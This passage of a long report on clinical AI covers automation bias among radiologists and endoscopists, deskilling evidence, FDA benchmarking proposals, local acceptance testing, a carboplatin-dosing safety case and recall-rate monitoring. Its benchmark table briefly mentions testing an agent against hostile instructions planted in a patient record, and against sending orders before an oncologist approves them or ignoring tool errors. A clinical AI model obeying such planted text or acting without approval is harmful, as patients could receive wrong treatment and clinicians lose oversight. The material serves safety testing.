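| AI correct by itself | 70 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the doctor spoils | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong answers that the doctor corrects | 15 | 5 |
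| Doctor and AI together | 78 | 86 |

The same doctor raises the accuracy of the weaker AI by eight points and lowers that of the stronger one by four, though patients are still better off with the stronger AI. To avoid lowering its accuracy, the doctor would have to reject no more than 5 of its 90 correct answers. As AI improves, doctors need to be more selective about when to overrule it.

These trials don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because the AI started from a case that somebody had already written up, with the relevant facts selected. In a clinic, someone first has to examine the patient, notice any symptoms missing from the record and find out what the patient wants. A model that scores 90% on written cases may score lower when it works from the facts that a busy doctor types in.

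The trials also score each answer against a rubric or a single diagnosis, so they can count a sensible decision to wait for a test result as a failure. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written material, whereas doctors learn the facts gradually during a consultation.

For similar reasons, a hospital cannot use the wrong-advice experiments to estimate how many errors its own doctors would follow. With a more ordinary mix of right and wrong output, AI can help doctors overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that radiologists had a higher average AUC with AI than without it when they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer.

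One randomised trial checked whether doctors in real care were copying from PreA, a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and calls this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring but less than compelling, because if PreA and the doctors usually reached the same assessment, copied notes would be hard to tell from independent ones. The comparison also does not show what the doctors did when PreA was wrong.

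Real screening might even make errors harder to catch. In the clinic with 63 cancers per 10,000 women, a detector with 80% sensitivity misses about 13 cancers, or one for every 770 women screened. A radiologist could work for days without seeing one of these cases. After the detector has been right hundreds of times in a row, the radiologist has little reason to expect an error on the next scan.

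### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who get used to AI help might also do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

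In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced a detector in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the detector.

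| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in examinations without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained so after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

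The detection rate with AI in the last column is lower than the earlier unaided rate, even though randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points on average. The difference could be due to chance. Doctors may also have become less careful on all days, or the patients or working conditions may have changed.

The workload and the mix of patients both changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the median age of the patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. In comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could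 lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits, which may be easier for a hospital to reverse than a loss of skill.

Some critics accept the fall but dispute the word "deskilling". In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does one part of a task reliably, doctors may practise that part less and turn their attention to others. The Polish doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before and after (0.062 and 0.063). They may therefore have overlooked mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare to settle the question. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

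A longer study in Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years with an AI detector in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. The study was not randomised, and a hospital where doctors were still improving may differ from one where they had already peaked.

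The Japanese data led to a further dispute. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more large adenomas there. It suggests that the detector may distract doctors with trivial growths. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but the detector may not be the cause. An invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma, so more of the seriously ill patients may have gone to the rooms without AI.

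The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. The Polish result is still a good reason for hospitals to record how well doctors perform without AI, especially if the software could fail during a working day.

### Reading first

A doctor who records an opinion before seeing the AI's can still switch to the AI's wrong answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When they graded the mammogram first, they changed a correct grade to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

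These rates are not strictly comparable, because a radiologist whose first grade was wrong had no correct grade to change. Even so, they offer little support for reading first as a safeguard. In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless calls it the cheapest protection available. He also recommends noting every disagreement with the software. The notes may be more valuable than the first reading, because after a year the department could use them to see where its software tends to fail.

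### Explanations

Pesapane's experiment also tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the AI's wrong grades about half as often (17.8% when they saw the AI's grade first and 17.2% when they read the image first). Radiologists with little experience benefited most, although each experience group had only two people.

The test probably made the heatmaps look more helpful than they are. Doctors saw them in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also changed the AI's grade by hand, while the heatmap presumably still came from the original calculation and could reveal the change. When a detector makes a real mistake, the grade and the heatmap come from the same faulty calculation. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study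 in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 points and explanations did not reduce the harm.

Written explanations can be worse than none. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

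| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Gain over radiologists working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists followed the system's wrong advice most often when it came as the first choice in a ranked list, even though the list also showed other possibilities. Agents that present ranked treatments may carry the same risk, although the experiment covered only diagnoses.

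Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation (last column). That gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' claim that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in this format. When the team looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

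### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

Warnings can direct doctors' attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which was deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on assessments by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

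This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, but it shares a weakness with the heatmap test. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. In practice, models may share a mistake, and the light would then be green when the doctor needs a warning. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

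The system can also hide doubtful advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients with sudden breathing failure. The AI assessed three possible causes, each with its own treatment. One group saw all its predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction.

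| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the unneeded treatments but not the omissions. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Others may have concentrated on the diseases with a visible score. Researchers who simulate deferral usually assume that doctors behave as if there were no AI, but this experiment shows that the assumption can be wrong. In cancer care, a tumour board could make the same mistake if an agent assessed two treatments and left a third to the doctors.

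The experiment also used an unusually good filter. It knew the right answers and withheld every wrong prediction, which no real system can do.

### Training and test cases

The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. In Jabbour's experiment, when predictions were withheld, omissions rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision software before and by 13 points among the others. The clinicians with prior experience were also more often physicians and tended to be older, so familiarity with the software may not be the reason for the difference.

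A hospital could also measure d, the second factor in the formula, under real working conditions by planting test cases in the ordinary worklist. A radiologist would occasionally receive an old mammogram with a known cancer and no mark from the detector. The experiments with wrong advice show that this measurement is possible, but none tested whether regular checks make doctors more watchful.

The results for one person would also be imprecise. A radiologist who finds 14 of 20 planted cancers has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Pooling a whole department's results would give a more precise estimate. Staff would also need a reliable way to keep the planted cases out of real patients' records.

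### Changing the software or practising without it

The hospital can also reduce the number of errors doctors have to catch. Taib's team recommends thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, because readers seem able to dismiss many false marks. If a lower threshold cut the detector's misses from 20% to 15% and readers still overlooked 61% of those cancers, the detector and readers together would miss about 9% of cancers instead of 12%. However, mammograms with more marks take longer to read. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

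To preserve doctors' unaided skills, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The records would be useful even if the practice didn't preserve skills. The Polish study gives reason to doubt that switching the AI off is enough. Its doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if they did lose skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Unaided sessions might work better if doctors saw afterwards what they had missed, but that also needs a trial.

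## Testing a system before patients depend on it

A hospital can find many of a system's faults before it affects any patients. Testing usually starts with old cases and moves step by step towards ordinary care. Each step can reveal errors that the earlier ones could not.

### From stored cases to a randomised trial

The easiest test is to run the system on stored cases with known outcomes. This shows whether the system can do the task and how often it is wrong. But if the cases come from the same collection as the training data, any shortcut the system learned will work on them too, and nobody will notice it. A language model may also have been trained on the test cases themselves, as GPT-4o may have been on the records used to test MIRA.

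Testing a model on stored cases from another hospital can reveal that it relies on shortcuts or does worse with unfamiliar machines or patients. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, tested a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. Although the model had been trained on more than 5 million X-rays, it found only 62.6% of lung nodules in a new group of patients from the company's own centres. After further training on 150,000 of the company's examinations, it found 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. These figures come from a press release, and detection improved more for nodules than for the other findings.

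Stored records are tidier than live ones, because late reports have arrived and staff have had time to correct filing mistakes. In a shadow deployment, the system runs on live records, but doctors do not see its output. During a shadow run in London, the Google team found that, with its old threshold, the system would recall far more women than the human readers did. A shadow run cannot show how doctors would respond to the output. It also cannot fully test an agent. If the agent orders a kidney test that the doctors did not order, no result comes back, and the hospital cannot see what the agent would have done next.

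Supervised use shows whether doctors catch errors and whether they have time to look for them. It also uncovers practical failures, such as when doctors in Boston had no chance to read AMIE's transcript before seeing the patient. Studies of supervised use are often small, so they can miss rare errors. Those with no comparison group also cannot show whether patients would have done just as well without the system.

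A randomised trial provides that comparison. MASAI could measure interval cancers among women whose radiologists had used the software, whereas a simulation relies on assumptions about how radiologists would behave. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm, and its result applies to the software version, machines and readers it included. If follow-up takes years, the manufacturer may have replaced the software before the result appears.

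A hospital can rely on a published trial for evidence of the system's effect on patients and test only how the system works with what is likely to differ locally, such as scanners, the record system and staffing.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA proposed a similar sequence for generative AI in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper requests advice and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA asked for answers to 26 questions by a deadline in October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

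Rick Abramson, who leads the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

A manufacturer can test a mammogram detector on a representative sample because the detector takes one kind of image and returns a score, but people can type almost anything into an agent. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA therefore looks to how medicine examines doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every case they might meet.

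### A detector and an agent on the grid

The amount of testing would depend on a grid that combines the four grades of independence with the harm, from limited to severe, that could follow from relying on a wrong output. In the FDA examples given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

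A detector that marks mammograms for a radiologist belongs near the low end of the grid for independence and near the severe end for consequence. The paper covers only generative AI, so this detector is just an illustration of how the grid works. If a screening service let the detector clear mammograms that nobody read, the detector would move to the autonomous end even though its software hadn't changed.

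An agent that recommends chemotherapy to a tumour board gives information that directs an action. If it also prepares the order for an oncologist to approve, it arguably acts under supervision. An error is severe in both cases because the wrong drug or dose can kill the patient.

These placements are debatable. A mark with a high score could count as information or as a prompt to recall the woman. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also wants the consequence axis to account for who reviews an output before anyone acts on it. That is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, but the experiments on automation bias show that a hospital cannot assume this will happen.

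According to Covington, the FDA has also not said how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean running a system through a large number of standard tests without involving patients in care. The manufacturer would choose from ten elements based on the system's use and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics, and the last column adds an example for a cancer agent.

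| Element | What the tests look for | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Sending patients to urgent care when they need it, and only then | A patient on chemotherapy reports a fever |
| Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation without refusing proper requests | A document in the record contains hostile instructions |
| Uncertainty and deferral | No false confidence | Two guidelines disagree about the next treatment |
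| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | A new drug conflicts with the patient's heart medicine |
| Gathering information | Useful questions and no premature conclusion | Nobody has tested the tumour for a decisive mutation |
| Calculation | Correct doses and units, and attention to implausible values | The record gives a weight of 700 kg |
| Communication | Clear language, no pressure, and no encouragement to trust it blindly | A patient asks what happens if she declines treatment |
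| Robustness | Consistent answers when wording or order changes | The scan report comes before the pathology report instead of after it |
| Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy | A patient describes symptoms in dialect |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, and stops for human approval | The laboratory system returns an error in place of a result |

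Ordinary medical exams cover the last element least. A model can identify the correct dose of a drug and still send the order before the oncologist has approved it. A developer could test for this kind of behavior by making a tool fail on purpose and checking whether the agent reports the missing result or carries on as if the result were normal. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has asked whether agents need extra oversight because they use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review.

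Manufacturers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. Their performance can differ greatly, as it did between Ferber's agent and GPT-4 without tools or documents.

Graders, including language models, would have to be independent of both the system's manufacturer and the developer of its underlying model. MIRA's evaluation would have difficulty meeting that standard because GPT-4o graded many answers from a system built on GPT-4o.

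A public test set may be a poor measure of a model because the model saw the questions in training, most models already score near the top, or the cases do not resemble real patients. To help with the first problem, the FDA suggests a confidential file in which developers could describe, among other things, where their training data came from. The file would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

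The U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefers tests of specific tasks to tests of "competency", because the general label could suggest that a system has human-like competence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points to a larger problem: the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should set the requirements that determine pass marks. For example, nobody can judge whether a score of 92% for calculation is good enough without first deciding how many wrong doses are acceptable.

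### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks cannot show how a system fits into real care, so the FDA lists five ways to confirm the results. They run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

1. Retrospective evaluation uses information from real past patients, with some synthetic cases where data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment moves the test to live cases.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, as Google did with AMIE.
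4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the system's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
5. A prospective study follows new patients and may assign them at random.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. For questions with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the system with either the consensus of a clinical panel or a "median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a treatment agent passes, because an agent that writes better plans than half of all oncologists might still fall well short of a specialist panel's consensus.

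### Less certainty before approval

The most disputed proposal is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA already runs a pilot, TEMPO, based on a similar idea. It lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual requirement for authorisation before sale, MedTech Dive reports.

Innolitics argues for the exchange. It says a study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company that has no income yet, whereas monitoring continues as the device and its patients change, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares device applications for clients, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks more generally that requirements rise in proportion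 to risk and take account of controls after approval.

The main argument against the exchange is that patients bear the risk of a fault until monitoring finds it. Monitoring may also be weaker than promised. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. MedTech Dive also reported that in an earlier consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed new monitoring rules that it considered duplicative or prescriptive. If manufacturers get easier approval but successfully resist strict monitoring, patients will have weaker protection both before and after a system is approved.

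Lenz adds that the FDA may need new powers to enforce some of the controls after approval. Its guidance already allows a similar exchange for other devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

In cancer care, the exchange is easier to defend for wrong doses, which a pharmacist may notice the same day, than for mammograms wrongly read as clear.

### How many cancers a local test needs

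Before a system goes live, a local acceptance test checks how it performs on the hospital's own machines and patients, which approval does not establish. The hospital first writes down the pass marks and fixes the software version and threshold, then runs the system on its own cases. Setting the pass marks in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result.

A hospital can do a quick first check by measuring how often the detector flags mammograms, which doesn't require knowing which patients have cancer. If it flags 11.3% of 2,000 recent mammograms, its true flag rate is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that. A hospital that expected 5% would know within weeks that the threshold is wrong for its machines.

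Measuring sensitivity takes much longer because only the women with cancer count. The approximate number of cancers needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. The last column assumes 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

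| Margin of error | Cancers needed | Unselected mammograms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 246 | 39,000 |
| 3 points | 683 | 108,000 |

A service that screens 20,000 women a year would need almost two years of mammograms for the middle row, and then more time for interval cancers to appear. The bottom row requires more women than MASAI enrolled. To judge machines or age groups separately, the hospital needs a set of cancers for each one.

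Even 246 cancers may be too few for a firm decision. If the hospital requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 75%, a detector with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass only about half the time. With about 500 cancers, it would pass roughly four times in five.

A small hospital can still detect a serious failure, and it can pool its cases with neighbouring hospitals that use the same machines. But it should be careful when interpreting results from few cases. When the iCAD detector found 23 of 35 cancers on the Philips machine, its true sensitivity could have been from about 50% to 80%.

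### What an enriched test set distorts

To save work, a hospital can build an enriched test set, which contains a much larger share of cancers than ordinary screening. It might take 246 cancer cases from its archive and add 1,000 randomly chosen healthy women. The hospital can then estimate sensitivity as precisely as it could from an ordinary screening sample with the same number of cancers, using about 3% of the mammograms. This saves the most work when radiologists have to read the images or confirm the reference standard for each woman.

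The enriched set gives a misleadingly high positive predictive value. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, the detector would correctly flag 197 women and wrongly flag 15, so 93% of flagged women would have cancer. In ordinary screening the figure is about 25%. The hospital can correct for this by counting each healthy woman in the sample as 39, because the sample's 1,000 healthy women represent about 39,000.

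The corrected figure is still imprecise. Because the sample included only 1,000 healthy women, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 97.7% to 99.3%. The positive predictive value could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 40%, a large difference for the clinic that has to see the recalled women. A larger sample of healthy women would narrow the range with little extra effort, because healthy women are easy to find.

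Reweighting cannot correct for a poor choice of cases. If the hospital includes only cancers that radiologists found at screening, it leaves out the difficult ones and overstates sensitivity. If it includes only healthy women with plainly normal images, and none with harmless lumps, it overstates specificity. If the cancers come from a specialist clinic with different machines, the system may score well by recognising the machine instead of the disease.

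An enriched set also doesn't show how radiologists will work with the software. Radiologists who find cancer in one of every five mammograms will expect to see it more than those who find it in one of every 160, so the hospital has to study its radiologists under normal conditions.

A treatment agent needs a different test, because several plans may be acceptable. Specialists can take past tumour board cases and agree in advance which options are acceptable and which are dangerous. They can also remove a decisive test result from some records to see whether the agent defers. If the agent makes no dangerous proposals, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate of such proposals, at 95% confidence, of about three divided by the number of cases tested.

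### A safety case for chemotherapy

A hospital can have good test results for a system without knowing whether the tests covered the important hazards. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the hazards that could make the claim false, the controls for each hazard, and evidence that the controls work.

Take an agent that proposes carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Doctors commonly calculate the dose with the Calvert formula:

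dose in mg = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate in ml/min + 25)

With a target of 5 and a filtration rate of 90, the dose is 5 × 115 = 575 mg. If the patient's filtration rate has since fallen to 40, the dose should be 5 × 65 = 325 mg. An agent that used the old result would propose a dose 77% too high.

The claim in a short safety case could be that when oncologists at this hospital use the tested version of the agent to propose carboplatin for adults, serious dosing errors reach patients no more often than they do now. The hospital would first need to count its current errors, for instance from the corrections that pharmacists record.

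| | Hazard: wrong dose | Hazard: overlooked kidney result |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The agent writes 325 mg in its note but 3,250 mg in the coded order | A new result arrives after the agent has searched the record |
| Controls | An ordinary program calculates the dose and fills in both the note and the order. The pharmacy system blocks doses above a maximum | The program fetches the latest result again when the oncologist approves. It blocks the order if the result is missing, too old or different from the one the agent used |
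| Evidence | Pharmacists check a large sample of orders by hand and plant errors to test the block | Staff add a late result to 300 test records and count the blocked orders. A shadow run shows how often real results arrive late |
| Remaining risk | The oncologist chooses the wrong target exposure | The result never reaches the hospital's record |

Each hazard needs its own control. A limit on the maximum dose would stop an order for 3,250 mg but not one for 575 mg, which is an ordinary dose for someone with healthy kidneys.

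The evidence also limits how strong the claim can be. Suppose the agent overlooks a new kidney result in 1 of 200 proposals, and the second check blocks all 300 test orders. By the rule of three, the check could still fail up to 1% of the time, so as many as 1 in 20,000 proposals could contain this error and pass the check. A pharmacist might catch some of those. But if the new result never reached the patient's record, the agent, the second check and the pharmacist would all be using the old one.

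The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and they can only list hazards they have thought of. Asking a pharmacist or nurse from outside the project to look for gaps would help with both problems. A new model version or laboratory system can make the evidence out of date, so the hospital has to review the case after such changes.

### The NHS clinical risk standards

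In England, two NHS standards require this kind of work for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the software into use. Both require a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer to oversee the work. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check which version applies before it starts. The separate requirements of medical device law still apply.

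For the carboplatin agent, the manufacturer's safety case under DCB0129 would cover the dose calculation and the second check of the kidney result. It could not cover a slow laboratory connection at one hospital or a pharmacy with fewer staff at weekends. The hospital has to address those hazards under DCB0160, starting with the manufacturer's hazard log and adding the hazards specific to its own site.

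The hazard log records how severe and how likely each harm is, before and after the controls. The standards do not set a minimum sensitivity for detectors or a maximum error rate for agents, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to choose those limits and justify them in their safety cases.

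## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a system

A safety case covers one version of a system, tested with the scanners the hospital had at the time. Later, a technician may change a scanner setting, the manufacturer may update the software, or doctors may come to rely on it more. Any of these can cause drift, a change in the system's performance over time. The hospital needs to notice drift early, but it can take years to learn that a cancer was missed.

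### Early and late measurements

In the London shadow run of Google's detector, the software finished reading a mammogram a median of 18 minutes after the screening, according to Kelly and colleagues. The first human reading came after about two days. A hospital can therefore check images and scores the same day, but biopsy results take longer, and interval cancers can emerge at any time until the next screening is due.

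| Measurement | Available after | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality and scanner settings | Minutes | A new scanner, or missing images | Errors on ordinary images |
| Distribution of scores | Minutes | A threshold that no longer suits the images | Cancers that score too low |
| Disagreement between doctor and AI | Days | A sudden change in either | Cancers that both overlook |
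| Recall rate | Days to weeks | Too many or too few recalls | A fall in sensitivity |
| Biopsy results | Weeks | Too many false alarms | Cancers in women nobody recalled |
| Interval cancers | Up to two years, or three in England | Missed cancers | Faults in a version installed since |

The most basic check is whether the system is receiving any images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 image-processing programs that it built. The weekly number of runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, changes to the computer systems had cut the program off from its images. The team retired that program because the hospital already had an alternative.

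Software can also look for unusual images and results without knowing the diagnoses. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested such a monitor on stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. It flagged a small share of the images as unusual, mostly because of quality problems that staff could fix. The output of the two AI products tested stayed stable for most findings. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

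None of the early measurements is good at detecting a loss of sensitivity. A service that examines 2,000 women a month, with 6.3 cancers per 1,000, would see about 13 cancers a month. If the detector's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, it would flag about eight of them instead of ten, and the monthly number varies by more than two through chance alone.

### Why a doctor's agreement is a poor substitute for the truth

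Hospitals often compare the AI's result with the doctor's, because they have both for nearly every case. But most screened women are healthy, so overall agreement is a weak measure of the AI's performance. If radiologists recall 3% of women, a detector that never flags a scan will match their decisions 97% of the time. The hospital should at least count agreement separately for flagged and unflagged scans.

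Agreement rates also hide the most important errors, the cancers that both the detector and the radiologist miss. If radiologists overlook 61% of the cancers that the detector misses, as in the experiment by Taib's team, the hospital's figures would count those cases as agreement. If radiologists relied on the detector even more, agreement would rise and they would miss more cancers.

Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject the AI's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, and they interpret the rise as a sign of growing automation bias. The readers may instead have learned when the AI was right, and agreement figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

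A better check is to have radiologists read a random sample without seeing the AI's result, then compare both readings with biopsies and later diagnoses. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the scans that software clears by itself, since ordinary audits of radiologists' reports would no longer cover them. In breast screening, the sample would have to be very large. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues found about one cancer per 7,700 scans that the software had labelled normal, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

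### A control chart for the recall rate

Recall rates go up and down even when nothing is wrong. A control chart plots the rate over time, with limits that show how much variation to expect from chance. When a point falls outside the limits, the hospital looks for a cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the limits have to keep false alarms rare without delaying real alarms too long.

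With an expected recall rate p and n examinations a month, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

For a rate of 3% and 2,000 examinations, the square root is 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points. This is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. The limits are therefore 1.86% and 4.14%. The service expects 60 recalls a month, and the alarm goes off at 83 or more, or at 37 or fewer.

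If nothing has changed, chance sets off this alarm in roughly 0.3% of months, or about once in 30 years. A hospital could use limits of two standard deviations instead (76 or more, or 44 or fewer), but it would then have a false alarm about every two years. That may be acceptable for one chart, but a hospital with 20 such charts, for different machines and age groups, would have nearly one false alarm a month.

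It is reasonable to investigate when any month falls outside the wider limits, or when two of three consecutive months fall outside the narrower limits on the same side. A single month outside only the narrower limits justifies a quick check of the data. If the service stops receiving results or learns of a dangerous error, it should act at once without waiting for the chart.

The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true recall rate rose to 4%, the wider limits would catch it in about 39% of months, so the alarm would take two or three months on average. At 3.5%, it would take more than a year. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, works better here because it adds up small deviations. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes it as effective for gradual drift. To detect a rise, the service could calculate each month

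new total = previous total + recalls − 65

and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Subtracting 65 instead of 60 keeps ordinary variation from building up. Suppose the alarm goes off above 30 and the service has 68, 74, 66, 73, 71 and 75 recalls in six months. The totals are 3, 12, 13, 21, 27 and 37, so the alarm goes off in the sixth month, although no single month came near 83. A second total would track falls.

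An alarm means only that something has probably changed. For example, more women may be attending for the first time. Kelly and colleagues report that first readers in the NHS data recalled 11.8% of women at their first screening and 5.5% of women overall. The investigators should check the mix of patients, then look for changes in scanners, software and staff around the date when the rate began to move.

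A fall in the recall rate should be taken as seriously as a rise, because a clinic notices extra patients but not the women it failed to recall. A fall can also be good news. After a Danish screening programme introduced AI, its recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46% while it found more cancers, according to *AI Cuts Radiologists' Workload in Mammography Screening*. A service that does 2,000 examinations a month would take about two years on average to detect a fall of that size using the wider limits.

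### Drift after a scanner upgrade

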